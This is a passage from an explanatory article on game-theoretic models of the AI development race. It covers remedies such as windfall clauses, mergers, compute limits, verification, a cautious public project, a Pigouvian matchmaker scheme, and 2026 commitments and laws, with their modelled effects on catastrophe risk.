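In Tan's model, the losing firm gets a share of the prize. Tan cites the windfall clause as a way to raise that share, but the clause gives the money to good causes instead. It would have the effect Tan describes only if the losing firm valued those causes or received part of the money.

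Firms would also have to trust each other to pay. The paper suggests that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits alone. A winner with AGI might still be powerful enough to ignore the courts. A pledge has the lowest expected cost while extreme profits seem unlikely, and that time may have passed for companies whose share prices already depend on enormous growth. In the running example, pledging half the prize would reduce the shareholder's expected payoff from +10 to zero.

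Labs could also remove the reward for moving fastest by publishing their discoveries. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately shared everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication would fall well short of this because labs could delay it or keep some research private. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the labs published.

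### Fewer developers or less computing power

Governments could reduce the number of competitors by allowing mergers or licensing only a few companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. In the simplified race, going from three firms to two lowers the risk of catastrophe from 17.4% to 15.5%.

A merger could also make the prize larger, since two firms may compete less on price than three, and customers would then pay more. If the prize rose from 50 to more than about 61, the two remaining firms would spend so much on speed that the merger would not reduce the risk. In Polborn's earlier model, two competitors can also be more reckless than three. The case for mergers is therefore weaker than the case for a rule that every developer has to follow.

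Limits on computing power can reduce the risk in a crowded race but increase it when there are only a few firms. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer can be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This would require a government to protect a few companies from competition and help pay for their work, which voters might not accept.

Gan's common rule limits the share of computing power that labs use to make AI more capable, not their total computing power. Labs could use the rest to serve customers, so they would keep earning money from their existing models. But inspectors would have to know what each chip was doing, which is much harder than counting chips.

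### Verification and credible promises

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* as a sign that the companies may face a coordination problem.

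If so, the firms need a way to check whether their rivals have slowed down. Tan suggests directly monitoring chips, holding independent safety audits, and requiring developers to show how their systems reach decisions. Safety certificates and forfeited deposits would depend on the same checks. Tan also recommends combining verification with a shared prize, because otherwise a firm that learns its rival is nearly finished may rush to deploy first.

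Monitoring may not be enough if firms distrust each other. In the main version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, every equilibrium ends in disaster if firms think it likely enough that a rival would never stop. Firms could build some trust by accepting inspections before they have anything dangerous to hide.

A firm may also gain by being the first to commit to a slower and safer pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm does this credibly, its competitors slow down too. In the simplified two-firm race, if A irrevocably limits its spending on speed to 13%, B reduces its own from 15.5% to 15%. A's payoff rises from 3.4 to 3.6, B's rises to 5.1, and the risk of catastrophe falls to about 14%.

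The commitment has to be modest, because if A limited itself to 10%, B would slow down further but A's payoff would fall to 3.3. It also has to be binding, because once B had slowed down, A would earn more by speeding up again. A company could make its promise more credible by signing contracts with penalties or giving an outside body the power to stop a launch.

Investors might resist such a commitment. *Who Can Say No?* argues that investors will not let the companies slow down, because the money already committed to computing power is a bet on speed. This may be too strong, since some investors would gain from a slower race, but a long pause would be expensive for a company with large fixed payments.

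### A cautious public project

A government could fund its own AGI project and instruct it to put safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can improve welfare, partly because the project could encourage private competitors to be more careful. Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach, according to UChicago Harris's account of the research.

In the simplified race, suppose a public project replaces one of three firms and spends only 5% of its resources on speed. The two remaining firms cut the share they spend on speed from 17.4% to 16%, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 17.4% to 14.5%. If the government instead adds a project to a two-firm race, as large as each firm and with its own computing power, the firms raise their share slightly, from 15.5% to 15.8%. The overall risk still falls to 14.4%, because the careful project sometimes wins.

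These gains depend on the project staying careful. A government that feared a foreign rival might tell the project to hurry, which would add another fast, well-funded competitor to the race.

### A scheme that pays for its own safety research

Most of these remedies need a government with power over all the developers, which does not exist internationally. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme. An independent organisation would find developers that could benefit from sharing chips, data or research, and arrange the deal. It would charge a fee matched to the extra danger from their faster progress, and spend the money on safety research. The fee is modelled on a Pigouvian tax, which is a charge equal to the harm an activity causes others.

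Kapelko builds on Tan's model. As the fund grows, safety research advances faster and the probability that AGI is safe rises. Eventually, there is no size of prize at which a player would deploy despite expecting a loss. If the follower receives 10% of the prize, and the other numbers match the table of thresholds, this happens when AGI has a 98.75% chance of being safe. If the follower receives nothing, it happens only when AGI is certain to be safe, so the scheme would work better if the prize were shared.

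Developers would take part only if the fee was less than their gain from the deal and less than the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko expects both conditions to hold easily, but they may conflict with the aim of charging for the full harm. In Tan's model, if three years of safety research give AGI an 80% chance of being safe, a deal that brings deployment forward by six months lowers that chance to about 74%. The expected loss rises by about 6 for each player, but by about 615 for a society that would lose 10,000 if the AGI were unsafe. Developers might accept a fee of 6, but a fee of 615 would end the deal or drive them to arrange it privately.

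Safety research can also make AI more capable, for example by helping engineers understand why a model fails. Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded work has this effect, a larger fund can't make the scheme work, because the extra funding also speeds up the race. The organisation would therefore have to measure how closely each project was tied to general capability and refuse to fund those above a limit. Researchers do not yet agree on how to judge this for some kinds of safety work.

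In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes it easier for firms to keep to a safe pace. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, so the firms would still need a reason to expect each other to hold back.

### Commitments and laws in 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 calls for four layers of protection at each of its six signatories. Gan lists them as internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards.

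The audits could provide some of the information needed for liability, insurance and a common rule. But the accord does not require the companies to publish the results, so the audits may do little to reassure rivals. It also lets each company choose its own speed. In Gan's model, labs that must spend 25% of their computing power on safety still face a 54% chance of catastrophe if they continue to race, but only about 4% if a common rule also limits their speed. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law, but they still would not limit speed.

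According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking for something closer to a common rule. The letter urges the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. The leaders of several AI companies have said they favour a slower pace, but these general statements don't commit a company to slow down even if its rivals agree to.

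An agreement between the companies might also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to fix prices or restrict output together. American law treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently. Under the "rule of reason", courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of banning it automatically. According to Gan, the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A shared testing standard would probably be easier to defend than a promise to delay new models, because a delay would deprive customers of better products. The companies would face less legal risk if a law required the delay than if they agreed to it privately.

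Existing liability rules mostly deal with ordinary harm. In the United States, victims can sue under state laws on negligence and defective products. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes its producer pay for certain injuries and damage caused by defects, even if the producer was careful. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. These rules give developers a reason to prevent accidents they could afford to pay for, but do not require them to put up money in advance to cover a catastrophe.

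California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.
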